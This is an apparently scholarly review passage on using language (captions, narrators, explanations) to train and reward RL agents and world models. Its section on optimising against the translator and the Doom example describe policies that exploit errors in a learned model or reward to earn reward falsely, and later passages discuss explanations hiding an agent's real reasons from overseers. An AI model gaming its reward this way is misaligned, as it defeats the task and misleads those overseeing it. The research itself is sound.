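Barker and Leonetti's last experiment does connect text to behaviour. They use the translator to train new policies. A person writes a goal such as "go to the red key", and a policy learns, inside the world model, to reach latent states whose translation contains those words. The reward is

R(sₜ) = 1 if the translation of s₀ … sₜ contains the goal and the translation of s₀ … sₜ₋₁ does not, and 0 otherwise.

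The policy therefore receives its reward at the step where the goal first appears in the text. A simpler method translates the whole rollout and rewards its final state, but if the agent reaches the key at step 5 and then wanders until step 31, that method also credits the wandering.

The test used a fixed room from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds for language tasks. The agent reaches an object when it stands next to the object and faces it. Barker and Leonetti trained the world model and translator on 50,000 steps of random actions, without reward, and then froze both. For each of four goals (the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box), they trained a policy from scratch in imagined rollouts of 31 steps. For comparison, they trained policies with the simpler method, and others with a reward predictor that had learned from labels showing when the agent had actually reached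 each goal.

After 100 policy updates, every policy succeeded in all of its trials in the real environment, across all four goals and all three methods. The methods differed only in how success grew during training inside the world model. There, Somniloquy's reward did about as well as the predictor trained on true labels, and the simpler method did worse.

So a translator can replace a hand-written reward function. The method depends on the narrator's wording, because a goal counts as achieved when its exact words appear in the text. Barker and Leonetti wrote the narrator themselves, so they could make sure its wording matched the goals. For future work, they suggest looser comparisons, such as having a language model judge whether the text implies the goal.

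They also suggest that people might want to ask the robot, for example, to take the wine the long way round through the hallway. If the narrator mentions hallways, this goal has the same form as the ones they tested. "Don't cross the carpet" would be harder, because rewarding rollouts whose text doesn't mention the carpet would also reward a policy that crosses it in a way the translator doesn't mention.

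### Optimising against the translator

The same weakness affects ordinary goals more mildly. A policy can earn the reward for "go to the red key" either by imagining a route that would really take it there or by reaching a state where the translator outputs those words by mistake.

Suppose the translator makes that mistake in one imagined state out of 1,000. A rollout has 31 states, so about 3% of rollouts would earn a false reward, even though this error rate would be excellent for a system that only writes reports. Early in training, a policy that acts almost at random might actually reach the key in 1% of rollouts, so about three quarters of its rewards would be false. Random errors do little harm, because the policy can't reproduce them reliably. But if the error is systematic, for example if the translator always mistakes one corner of the room for the red key, the policy can learn to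 go to that corner, and each further update will make it more likely to do so.

Training a policy this way also makes the translator's text useless for checking that policy. Each update favours rollouts that the translator describes as successes. Eventually the translator will describe nearly every plan as "go to the red key", including plans that lead to the wrong corner. The translator's accuracy on states from other policies is a poor guide to its accuracy on the states this policy learns to reach.

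*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a similar failure with a learned model of the video game Doom, though without any language. The agent had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from ever firing or put out fireballs that had begun to form. These tricks didn't exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the amount of randomness in the model.

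| Randomness during training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random actions | – | 210 |

When the model had little randomness, the agent got a nearly perfect score in it but did slightly worse than random actions in the actual game, partly because the model's monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. More randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such policies usually fail because they visit states unlike the model's training data. They add that access to the model's internal state helps the agent find such policies. A Dreamer actor also has access to its model's internal state.

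*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalizes the problem. A model is exploitable if some policy π earns more than another policy π′ in reality but less in the model. The paper proves that on any sufficiently rich set of policies, including the set of all policies that depend only on the current state, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or every policy earns the same. The same proof covers imperfect reward functions. Somniloquy's policies depend on both a world model, which can predict the wrong events, and a translator, which can reward the wrong states.

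The theorem shows that a misranked pair exists, which doesn't mean that training will find it or that it will matter. The paper also derives a condition that limits the damage. Let δ be the model's largest error in predicting the next state, measured as a total variation distance over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and reality can't then disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction, provided that

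1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ),

where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the policy looks. For a policy that looks 31 steps ahead, and a tolerance of 0.1, δ has to stay below about 0.0001. This is a worst-case requirement for environments with finitely many states, and it covers only the world model. The translator's mistakes come on top.

Scoring errors can matter even if the world model is perfect. Barbeau and colleagues compared their LAGO planner, which turns an instruction into target latent states, with planners that use separate vision-language models to score how well an image fits the instruction. LAGO did better even when the other planners could use the environment's true dynamics, so in those cases the scoring must have been the weak part.

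### Why one fixed room tests little of this

Barker and Leonetti's policies all reached their goals in the real environment, so none ended up exploiting the translator. But the test gave them little opportunity to do so. According to *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026), exploitation occurs in situations that are rare in the training data, and a fixed room has few of those. A room with 36 free cells, for example, allows 144 combinations of position and facing direction. In 50,000 random steps, the agent would visit each about 350 times on average, so the world model and the translator would have trained on almost everything a policy could do there.

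The simpler reward method also suggests that the task was easy, because its policies reached every object even though it rewards the wrong states by design. If a known flaw in the reward doesn't change the final success rate, subtler flaws in the translation could easily go unnoticed.

A harder test would change the layout in every episode and include objects that random exploration seldom reaches. It would track how often the translator's output describes success and how often the policy actually succeeds as training continues. In Doom, the equivalent numbers were 2086 and 193. Barker and Leonetti already record both, so this test would need new environments but no new method.

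For an overseer to notice an agent exploiting errors in the world model, the narrator would also have to describe the agent's route, not just the objects it reaches. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches its goal in three imagined steps, instead of the proper seven, because the model lets it pass through a wall. Somniloquy's BabyAI narrator would describe both the three-step and the seven-step rollout as reaching the object. That description would be faithful, since the model does represent the agent as having arrived, but it would leave out the passage through the wall.

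To fix this, they show people two imagined rollouts and ask which is more physically plausible, because asking which does the task better could reward the shortcut. They then train the world model on the answers, choosing rollouts from situations where the model is uncertain. In a test on simulated mazes of 10 × 10 cells, a program with access to the true dynamics answered in place of people, and training on 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same approach might work for a translator, with people judging which of two descriptions better fits a decoded rollout.

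It would also help to keep training the world model and translator on the policy's new experience. In Somniloquy, both stay frozen while the policy learns, so that experience can't correct them. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot system, World-VLA-Loop, that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often on the states that a changed policy visits. Somniloquy's narrator could describe the new episodes too, and the translator would learn that the corner isn't the red key. A real home has no narrator, so a person would have to notice the mistake and describe it.

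Some systems reduce the risk by searching less. Wu and colleagues' language model chooses among six plans. *Verify2Act* (2026) presents a similar robot planner, in which a vision-language model proposes a few plans, a world model predicts their results as latent states, and a critic scores those results against the instruction. An inaccurate score can still lead to the wrong plan, but scoring a few candidates gives far fewer chances to hit an error than hundreds of policy updates. However, the planner can't find a good plan that isn't among the candidates.

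## Agents that learn to predict explanations of their own choices

Barker and Leonetti did not test whether Somniloquy's policy used what the text described. Better evidence that predicting language can change what a policy relies on comes from agents with no world model. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, trained agents to pick the right object in a room and also to predict a sentence about why each choice was right or wrong. In one experiment, the agents went on to follow whichever feature their sentences had mentioned, although the reward fitted two other features equally well. (Predicting language was not new in itself: Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, had an agent predict instruction words from what it saw, as one of four auxiliary losses that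 together gave the fastest learning on a task where reward alone taught it nothing.)

### Reward and language train the same memory

The agent has a visual encoder and a transformer memory, which combines the current image with earlier images and the last reward. At each step the memory outputs a vector that is the input to four heads. The policy head chooses an action, the value head estimates future reward, the image head reconstructs the current image, and the explanation head, a small LSTM, outputs a sentence. Training uses IMPALA, one of the methods without a world model that Lin and colleagues compared with Dynalang.

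A program writes the reference sentences from the environment's true state and the agent's actions. When the agent stands next to an object, the program describes it, for example as a red striped triangle in the corner. Lampinen and colleagues call this a property explanation. After the agent has chosen an object, the program writes a reward explanation, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The agent has to predict both kinds of sentence but never receives them as input, so it can act without them after training.

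In the 2D version of the task, the training loss is roughly

L = L_RL + 0.033 · L_text + L_image,

where L_RL combines the policy and value losses. The weight on L_text looks tiny, but Lampinen and colleagues chose it so that the text and the reward would contribute about equally early in training.

All three terms change the weights of the memory. In Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer, the actor's gradient never reaches the latent states. Here, if the language loss makes the memory record an object's shape, the reward gradient can adapt that record until the policy can use it easily, or weaken it if the policy does better without it. Language and policy are therefore more likely to share a representation than in Dreamer. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, since the heads have separate weights and an agent could still store two copies of the same fact.

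### Finding the odd one out

Each room contains four objects that vary in colour, texture, position, and either shape (in 2D) or size (in 3D). One object is unique in one of these respects, and the agent earns a reward for choosing it. In every other respect the objects match in pairs, so the agent has to compare all four to identify the odd one out.

In the 2D version, agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents that didn't (five runs each). The 3D version is harder because the agent sees only part of the room at once and has to compare objects from memory. There, agents chose correctly 92.7% of the time when they predicted explanations and 29.5% when they didn't (three runs each). Choosing at random would be correct 25% of the time.

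The 2D agents without explanations learned mainly the easy features. They quickly learned to find an object with a unique position, partly learned to use colour, and hardly learned to use shape or texture. When Lampinen and colleagues made a version of the task where only position and colour mattered, agents without explanations learned as fast as those with them. The explanations helped when the features that agents first learned from reward weren't enough to solve the task. This may be one reason why Somniloquy's language loss made no significant difference in Crafter.

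All the 2D agents were trained to reconstruct images, including those that scored 61.9%, so reconstruction was not enough in 2D. Removing it from agents trained with explanations didn't change the pattern of results. The 3D agents were trained without reconstruction, so the 3D experiment doesn't show whether predicting images would have helped. It might have, because predicting future images made colours and shapes decodable from the SimCore agent in a 3D room, while training on reward alone did not. Lampinen and colleagues also say that generative models might help agents learn most of these tasks without explanations.

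### When three features predict the reward equally well

The most informative experiment uses rooms where the agent can't learn from the reward which feature to follow. In each 2D training room, three objects have the same colour, shape and texture. The fourth differs in all three, and choosing it earns the reward. An agent that looks for the unusual colour, shape, texture or any combination of them will be right every time, so L_RL is the same for all these rules.

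In the test rooms, one object has an unusual colour, another an unusual shape, a third an unusual texture, and the fourth has no unusual features. The agent's choice shows which feature it follows.

Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only one feature per group. For the shape group, for example, both the property and the reward explanations described only shape. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agents chose the object with the unusual feature, and the standard deviation across three runs.

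| Feature | Agents without explanations | Agents whose explanations mentioned only this feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 55.4 ± 2.6 | 95.5 ± 0.9 |
| Shape | 24.2 ± 7.6 | 87.5 ± 2.9 |
| Texture | 15.4 ± 6.7 | 86.2 ± 0.9 |

Three runs is a small sample, but the differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Texture is the most striking case because agents without explanations mostly ignored it.

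The sentences contained no instruction to choose by shape, and the agent could predict them without working out that a shape was unique. In these rooms, a rewarded object is always unique, and the memory receives the last reward as input, so the explanation head can infer the words "correct" and "uniquely" from the reward. Only the name of the shape has to come from the image. Plausibly, the language loss made shapes easy to read from the memory, and the policy then learned to use the feature that was easiest to read, but the experiment doesn't isolate this mechanism.

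A later experiment makes the account more convincing. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, using agents that learned by imitating an expert's recorded actions. These agents also followed the feature in their explanations. In the original experiment, the text could in principle have changed how an agent explored, and so what it learned from. An imitating agent doesn't collect its own experience, so the effect most likely comes from the weights that the policy and the explanation head share. But the two papers share several authors and the environment, so this is not an independent replication.

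For the shape group, moving the unusual shape to another object changes which object the agent chooses. This comes close to showing that the policy uses the described content. But because the change is made to the room itself, it alters every record of shape in the memory, so the result doesn't show that the policy reads the same record as the explanation head.

We don't know whether the same thing would happen in Dreamer. A Dreamer agent's reward predictor could learn to predict reward from colour or from shape, and its actor could then follow either one. A language loss about shape would have to influence both the reward predictor and the actor, and it could do so only through the latent state. The 2D result is somewhat encouraging because those agents also reconstructed images, as Dreamer does, and the text still determined which feature they followed.

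### Learning to experiment

In another version of the task, the agent has to discover which feature matters, because it can't observe this directly. Each episode has four trials, and the same single feature (colour, shape or texture) counts in all of them. In the first three trials, the agent has a magic wand that can change one feature of one object. For example, it can make an object unique in colour, pick it up, and see whether it earns a reward. In the last trial, the agent has no wand, and a different object is unique in each feature. A correct choice in this trial earns a reward of 10, compared with 1 in the earlier trials.

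In the harder episodes, the features come in pairs. If two objects are red and two are blue, turning one red object blue leaves the other as the only red one, so the agent has to change one object and pick up a different one.

Agents that predicted explanations succeeded in 96.9% of the easy episodes and 90.5% of the hard ones, compared with 24.0% and 24.6% for agents that didn't (four runs each). The imitating agents also learned these tasks better when they predicted explanations.

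The reward explanations in this version name the feature that counts, even after a wrong choice, so learning to predict them strongly encourages the memory to keep the results of earlier trials. For example, suppose the agent tests colour and earns nothing. The answer must be shape or texture, so the best possible explanation head gives each a probability of one half and has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that word. If the agent then tests shape and also fails, the answer must be texture, and the loss can fall to zero, but only if the memory still holds the result of the colour test. Otherwise, colour and texture both remain possible and the loss stays at 0.69 nats. The policy needs the same information to win the last trial.

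The narrator in this task identifies the hidden variable that determines the reward, whereas most narrators describe a scene without regard to what the policy needs. Success on this task is therefore more evidence that a well-chosen prediction target helps than that language in general does, and a head that predicted one of three labels might work as well. Lampinen and colleagues say that predictions in other forms could probably serve the same purpose.

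### Which sentences help

Several controls test whether the content of the text matters. Sentences drawn at random from all possible explanations gave no benefit in any task, so an extra loss of the same kind isn't enough on its own. Agents trained on sentences that fitted the room but ignored the agent's behaviour learned nothing on the wand tasks, but on the basic 2D task they eventually did about as well as agents with full explanations, though they learned much more slowly.

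Lampinen and colleagues conclude that explanations should depend on what the agent does. Their comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the sentences that didn't depend on the agent's behaviour were also unpredictable. On about 10% of steps, the program picked one at random from all those that could apply in the room. Even an agent that remembered all four objects perfectly couldn't predict which one the next sentence would describe, so its loss would be at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A fairer control would always describe the same object, such as the one nearest the door, whatever the agent did.

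Receiving the explanations as input didn't help. When the agent also had to predict them, receiving them as input removed some of the benefit of prediction, presumably because the explanation head could copy the sentence it had just received. Copying might also partly explain why Lin and colleagues saw no meaningful change when they made R2D2 reconstruct its current image and text. Reading text could still be useful in other settings, since a property explanation, unlike HomeGrid's hints, describes an object right next to the agent.

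Teaching the same properties through reward didn't help either. In half the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. It learned the odd-one-out task no faster than an agent without this practice, even when the two tasks had separate policy heads.

Either property explanations or reward explanations alone were enough in 2D. In 3D, property explanations accounted for most of the benefit, perhaps because they helped the agent remember objects it could no longer see. On the hard wand episodes, agents learned nothing without reward explanations. These comparisons included only two runs with each kind of explanation alone.

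The language loss also fell substantially before the agents mastered the task. This fits the idea that predicting the text builds features that the policy then uses, but the order of events doesn't prove it. A more direct test would be to train an agent on the text first, remove the explanation head, and see whether the policy still learned faster.

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) found in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* that the wording of a description can affect which patterns a policy exploits. Their agent uncovers tiles on a 4 × 4 board and tries to find all the red ones without uncovering white ones. People made some of the boards, choosing tile colours to fit a very simple rule. A neural network generated the control boards, which had similar statistics. People do better on the human-made boards, but the plain agent did better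 on the control boards, even though it had trained only on the human-made ones.

Kumar and colleagues then added a loss for predicting the sentence vector of a description of the whole hidden board. When people had written the descriptions, the agent did better on the human boards and worse on the control boards, as people do. Template sentences that listed the position of every red tile improved performance on both kinds of board, but the agent still did better on the control boards. A loss for reproducing the board itself didn't produce the human pattern either.

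The templates contained all the facts but none of the concepts, such as "U shape", that people use to summarise a board. A narrator that fills in templates may therefore do little to change a policy's habits unless its author has built in the right concepts. Words weren't essential here either, since representations from a program-writing system had the same effect as human descriptions when the system could create reusable subroutines, which served as its concepts.

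*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) is a recent successor that covers many more tasks. It describes agents trained on 60 grid-world tasks whose goals and rules were hidden from them. The method, STRAT, adds a head that predicts five templated lines about the agent's position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. With ten runs per task, STRAT did better than the same agent without the head on all the medium-difficulty tasks and 40% of the hard ones. Both agents solved the easy tasks, and neither solved the remaining hard tasks or the hardest group.

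On one of the medium tasks, predicting only the lines about position and the last action worked about as well as predicting all five lines. Predicting only the goal and subgoal lines did poorly, with an average return of around 0.1. A possible reason is that each agent's goal never changed, since the separate learning curves suggest that each agent trained on a single task. The head could then learn the goal line as a fixed string, and predicting it would not improve the memory.

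STRAT's head also predicts each of the 90 words separately, from the memory vector and the word's position in the text. Its output is therefore closer to a set of labels in sentence form than to the output of a text decoder. Nasir and colleagues compare STRAT only with an agent that has no auxiliary loss, so the gains could come from predicting the facts, regardless of format.

### Whether the text describes the agent's reasons

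A reward explanation says why a choice earned its reward, which may not be why the agent made it. In the training rooms where colour, shape and texture all predict the reward, an agent that looks only for the unusual colour still has to predict "correct because it is uniquely square", and this prediction is right every time. The language loss can't distinguish this agent from one that looks for the shape.

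The household robot could have the same problem. Suppose the hallway was both tiled and brightly lit in every home where the robot trained, and the narrator always printed "I took the hallway because it is tiled". A robot that heads for the light can learn this sentence as easily as one that heads for the tiles. In a home with a dark hallway and a bright dining room, the robot that heads for the light would carry the wine across the new carpet, and the overseer could not have predicted this from its earlier explanations.

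The test rooms with separated features would have been a good place to check for this, because the explanation may not match the choice there. Lampinen and colleagues report which object the agents chose but not what the explanation head output. Agents in the shape group failed to choose the unusual shape in 12.5% of tests. If one of them chose the object with the unusual colour instead, its explanation head couldn't output that colour had decided the choice, because it had never trained on a sentence about colour. It might output that the choice was wrong because the other objects have the same shape.

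In the other 87.5% of tests, a sentence about shape would probably have been right about the policy, because the language loss had made the policy follow shape. The head never learned to detect what the policy follows, so an overseer could not tell from its output that a particular choice was an exception.

Nasir and colleagues go further and describe STRAT's text as a readable account of what the agent believes. A probe learned facts such as whether the target is visible more easily from STRAT's memory vector than from the plain agent's, which supports the claim that STRAT's states can be described. But nearly all the reference text describes the simulator's true state, not the agent's beliefs. Nasir and colleagues also don't test whether the policy uses the facts in the text.

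In STRAT's text, the line about the last action ends with "closer", "farther" or "same". Unlike the rest of the text, this word has a reference that comes from the agent's own value head. If the value head wrongly estimates that the agent has made progress, the correct word is still "closer". Performance changed little when Nasir and colleagues replaced this word with one based on true distances, so using a reference that describes the agent did little or no harm. However, the word describes the value head's estimate, and the policy head may respond to something else.

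The closest work to the missing test used language models. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their own answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The reference explanations came from running the original model with and without the hint. These explanations therefore described the model's behaviour, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' sentences described the task. Training also changed the model's answers somewhat, so some reference explanations fitted the original model but not the trained one.

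In those cases, the trained models' explanations matched their own current behaviour 79% of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. The models reached these rates only when a second loss kept their answers close to the original model's. Without that loss, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

Guo and colleagues also copied the models' internal activations from one prompt into another and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across layers and word positions, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second loss. The answer and the explanation evidently depended on much of the same computation. This overlap is less surprising in a language model, which produces both through the same output layer, than it would be in an agent with separate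 heads.

An odd-one-out agent could learn from similar references. The simulator could swap the colours of two objects, rerun a copy of the agent, and record whether its choice changed. Unlike a reward explanation, this record would differ between an agent that follows colour and one that follows shape. The references would probably need regular updates. Guo and colleagues' results suggest they must stay fairly close to the model's current behaviour, and an agent learning from scratch changes far more during training than a language model that already knows how to answer.

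## Visual representations shaped by captions before any policy is trained

Lampinen and colleagues' agents learned the sentences and the task together. Experimenters can instead train a network to process images using captioned pictures or videos first, then freeze it and train a small policy on its output. Unlike robot policies that train on text and actions at once, such a policy can't change the representation, so it has only the information that the earlier training kept.

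### Voltron: reading a caption or writing one

Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, trained a system called Voltron on 168,000 short clips of people handling objects, with captions such as "peels the carrot". Voltron is a masked autoencoder: training hides some square patches of each frame, an encoder turns the visible patches into vectors, and a reconstructor predicts the hidden patches from those vectors. The caption enters in one of two ways:

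- Conditioning: the encoder reads the caption along with the visible patches, and the network has to reconstruct the hidden ones.
- Generation: the encoder gets an empty caption, and the network has to reconstruct the hidden patches and also write the caption, word by word.

A parameter α sets the balance. For each training example, the program chooses generation with probability α and conditioning otherwise, so the average loss is

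L = (1 − α) · L_rec(with caption) + α · [L_rec(without caption) + L_caption].

The network never reads and writes the same caption, because the encoder could then simply pass the words through.

Only generation is a language loss like Somniloquy's, which rewards the representation for keeping what the caption mentions. Conditioning may do nearly the opposite. Write V for the visible patches, M for the hidden ones and C for the caption. Then

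I(M; V, C) = I(M; C) + I(M; V | C).

The caption supplies the first term, so the encoder needs the visible patches only for what the caption doesn't specify. Karamcheti and colleagues give the example of a black curved object above a wooden surface, which could be part of a bowl, a briefcase or a chair. If the caption mentions a black coffee mug, the encoder can use its capacity for the mug's edges and texture. They call this explanation speculative and support it by showing that reconstruction error is lower with captions. But the error would be lower even if the explanation were wrong, because a caption that names the mug helps to predict the hidden patches.

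They trained three versions. V-Cond and V-Dual take captions as input and never generate them (α = 0). V-Cond takes one frame, while V-Dual takes two from the same clip. V-Gen also takes two frames, but generates captions half the time (α = 0.5). For comparison, they retrained two earlier methods on the same frames: MVP, a masked autoencoder without language, and R3M, which learns to match frames with captions and does no reconstruction. They then froze every network and trained a small head for each task.

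| Frozen network | Finding places to grip (precision, %) | Finding the object a phrase describes (precision, %) | Simulated kitchen, 10 demonstrations (success, %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R3M | 40.6 | 63.3 | 14.7 |
| MVP | 61.5 | 49.6 | 26.7 |
| V-Cond | 80.7 | 89.4 | 27.3 |
| V-Dual | not tested | not tested | 33.1 |
| V-Gen | not tested | not tested | 30.3 |

The gripping result is the most surprising because the task involves no words. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the captions from V-Cond's training and changed nothing else, precision fell from 80.7% to 65.8%. On the phrase task it fell from 89.4% to 53.4%, but part of that gap arises because V-Cond processes the phrase and image together, whereas a network without language has a separate text vector added afterwards. In the kitchen with 25 demonstrations, success was 38.2% with captions and 33.1% without. Both figures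 have an uncertainty of about 5 points, so captions may not have helped there.

V-Gen scored 2.7 points below V-Dual in the kitchen and 5.1 points below it with a larger network (32.1% against 37.3%), which may mean that writing captions made control worse. But these figures have no error bars, and V-Gen also reads captions only half as often as V-Dual because it writes them the other half of the time. If reading captions helps, V-Gen could score lower even if writing them does no harm. A version that skipped half the captions and wrote none would separate the two effects.

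In short preliminary runs with α = 0.75, control got significantly worse and reconstruction stopped improving early, but Karamcheti and colleagues didn't finish these runs and advise caution about them. The ranking also reversed on another control benchmark, where a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom moves a ball or turns a pen, and V-Gen and R3M tended to do best. They suggest this may be because kitchen tasks depend on exactly where a handle is, while the hand tasks show a single object on a clean background and mostly require judging progress toward a target. Training with more caption writing probably makes control somewhat less precise, but the evidence is thin and doesn't cover every task.

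The form of the text loss matters too. Karamcheti and colleagues trained another network to fill in missing words in captions instead of generating whole captions. Its text loss fell to zero within 20 passes through the data, and it did worse than the network without captions on all three tasks they compared, scoring 52.8% on gripping. They blame overfitting to short, predictable captions. Text from a narrator that fills in templates is equally predictable.

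V-Gen is the only version that can score a description. Given a video and the sentence "opening the faucet", it can compute the probability its caption generator assigns to that sentence at each moment. The probability rose as a person or robot touched the handle and the water started. This was a qualitative test on a few videos, and it concerned how well the sentence matched the frames. Karamcheti and colleagues didn't run the caption generator while a policy was acting, or test whether the policies used the captioned content.

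### Hiding objects and describing them in LanGWM

*LanGWM* (Poudel, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) adds caption-conditioned reconstruction to a world-model agent based on DreamerV2. It masks boxes around up to three objects in the camera image and fills in a sentence template with each object's type, rough direction and distance. The encoder combines the sentence with the rest of the image, but the decoder receives only the image vectors and has to reconstruct the scene's depth from them, including the hidden objects. If the sentence mentions a table on the left, the encoder has to include that information in the image vectors. The policy learns in imagined rollouts, as in Dreamer, and the trained agent always receives an empty description.

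They tested navigation to a given point in three simulated homes that the agents hadn't trained in, after 100,000 steps of experience.

| Agent | Success rate (three runs) |
| --- | --- |
| DreamerV2 | 1.3% |
| DreamerV2 with randomly altered training images | 5.5% |
| LanGWM | 6.8% |
| LanGWM, objects hidden, no text | 1.5% |
| LanGWM, objects not hidden, no text | 1.7% |
| DreamerV2 with Grounding DINO, a large pretrained object detector | 37.1% |

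LanGWM beats the better DreamerV2 agent by 1.3 points, but Poudel and colleagues give no measure of the spread between runs, and the two agents tie on a score that also accounts for path length. They conclude that the agent needs both the hidden objects and the text. But they didn't test an agent that gets the text while ordinary random patches are hidden, so their results don't show that hiding whole objects matters.

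LanGWM takes sentences as input but never produces text, and its loss covers depth and reward. The method might make the latent states easier to describe, but testing this would require a separate translator to turn them into text.

### A decoder that its designers throw away

The benefit of predicting captions doesn't depend on anyone reading them afterwards. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, trained a classifier with the loss

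L = L_class + λ · L_text.

The network turns each image into a vector and averages the vectors of a class's examples into a prototype. It classifies a new image by how similar its vector is to each prototype. During training, a text decoder also generates a description of the class from the prototype. The weight on this description loss, λ, is 20 for drawings of shapes and 5 for photographs of birds. Mu and colleagues discard the decoder after training. Unlike in Voltron, the captions and the classification task shape the network together.

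In the shapes task, the classifier receives four images that share a spatial relation between two objects and predicts whether a new image shows the same relation. In the bird task, it receives one photograph of each of five species.

| Method | Shapes | Birds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No captions | 60.6% | 58.0% |
| Captions as a loss, decoder discarded | 67.3% | 61.2% |
| Classification through a generated description | 66.6% | 54.0% |

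The last method generates a description of the examples and compares new images with it. On birds, it did worse than a classifier without captions, partly because the descriptions contained mistakes. The discarded decoder generated similar text, also with mistakes, but the caption loss still helped, so accurate classification is no evidence that the descriptions were accurate.

Mu and colleagues also explain why an earlier version of this idea failed to beat its baseline. That version used one network for the examples and another for the new images, and only the first learned to predict captions. The language loss never reached the second network, which resembles the two-copies problem.

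Mu and colleagues expect that predicting lists of attributes instead of captions would bring similar gains, though people find captions more natural to write.

### What captions leave out

Captions usually name objects and actions but seldom give exact positions, speeds, or the force with which a gripper touches something. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, notes that training on captions teaches an encoder semantics but does not require it to learn geometry.

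LanGWM's templates are more precise than most captions, but they still lose a lot of detail. Under one of its two rules, "front" means the centre of the object lies anywhere in the middle half of the image. With a 90-degree-wide camera view, that strip is two metres across at a distance of two metres, far wider than a doorway. If an object is equally likely to be anywhere across the 160-pixel image, its exact column carries 7.3 bits of information, while the choice between "left", "front" and "right" carries 1.5.

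A policy can need information that a caption leaves out. Suppose the household robot reaches for the glass of wine, and its latent state holds the kind of object, the distance from gripper to stem, and the speed of the arm. A translator outputs "I am reaching for the wine glass". The sentence is accurate and faithful, and the policy uses its content, since changing the glass to a mug in the latent state would send the arm elsewhere. But the sentence omits the distance and the speed, which determine whether the robot grips the glass or knocks it over, so two states with the same caption can lead to different movements.

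Contact is even harder to describe in a caption, because a firm grip and a slipping one look alike and get the same caption until the glass falls, but the policy has to tighten its grip before then. Descriptions also change too slowly to guide individual actions. Karamcheti and colleagues recorded their real-robot demonstrations at ten steps per second, so one sentence about a two-second reach would cover 20 steps.

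A caption loss doesn't reward keeping details that the captions omit, but another loss, such as image reconstruction, may do so. The captions become a problem when the network lacks the capacity to represent everything. A narrator program could also print distances and speeds so that the language loss rewards keeping them, but an overseer would then have to read something closer to a table of sensor values than a description.

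### Comparisons of visual encoders in 2025 and 2026

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPS*, compared fifteen public visual encoders (fourteen for images and one for video) with one of their own, all frozen. They trained probes to recover the positions of objects in scenes with a simulated robot arm, then trained policies for the arm using some of the same encoders. They also trained world models on the encoders' output and used them for planning on PushT (the block-pushing task) and Reacher (which involves a jointed arm).

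| Encoder | Training | Position error (relative) | Arm policies | PushT planning | Reacher planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | matching images with captions | 1.19 | 75.0% | not tested | not tested |
| SigLIP 2 | captions and image-only objectives | 1.16 | 81.4% | 84% | 74.0% |
| DINOv2 | images only | 0.94 | 78.4% | 88% | 76.7% |
| DINOv3 | images only | 0.87 | 79.0% | 88% | 86.0% |
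| ALPS | captions and image-only objectives | 0.83 | 83.4% | 90% | 78.7% |

SigLIP 2 retains positions about a third less accurately than DINOv3, yet policies trained on it did slightly better. An arm policy receives a new image at every step and can correct its errors, which may make small position errors less harmful. A planner depends on the world model's forecasts, and planning with DINOv3 did better on both tasks in the table. Forecasts of Reacher's joint angles five steps ahead were off by 2.0 degrees with SigLIP 2, compared with 1.0 with DINOv3. On PushT, though, DINOv3 reached only two more of the 50 goals.

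The best recent evidence on the effect of writing captions comes from versions of ALPS that Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained for a tenth of the usual time. All of them learned to match images with captions. Removing the additional loss for writing captions lowered the position error by 4.3%, and by about 10% after a further stage of image-only training. Removing pixel reconstruction lowered it even more (8.5% before that stage). Removing both, along with a loss for matching patches between views, raised the error slightly. Caption writing therefore seems to compete for capacity, but so do other useful objectives, and their effects are not additive.

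The full ALPS encoder shows that one network can represent both language and geometry. Its last training stage used only images and trained the network to predict the features of one crop of a picture from another crop. This reduced its position error by 17% and barely changed how well it matched images with captions. The same training reduced SigLIP 2's position error from 1.16 to 0.89, but its accuracy at finding the right caption for an image fell by 7.5 to 11.4 points.

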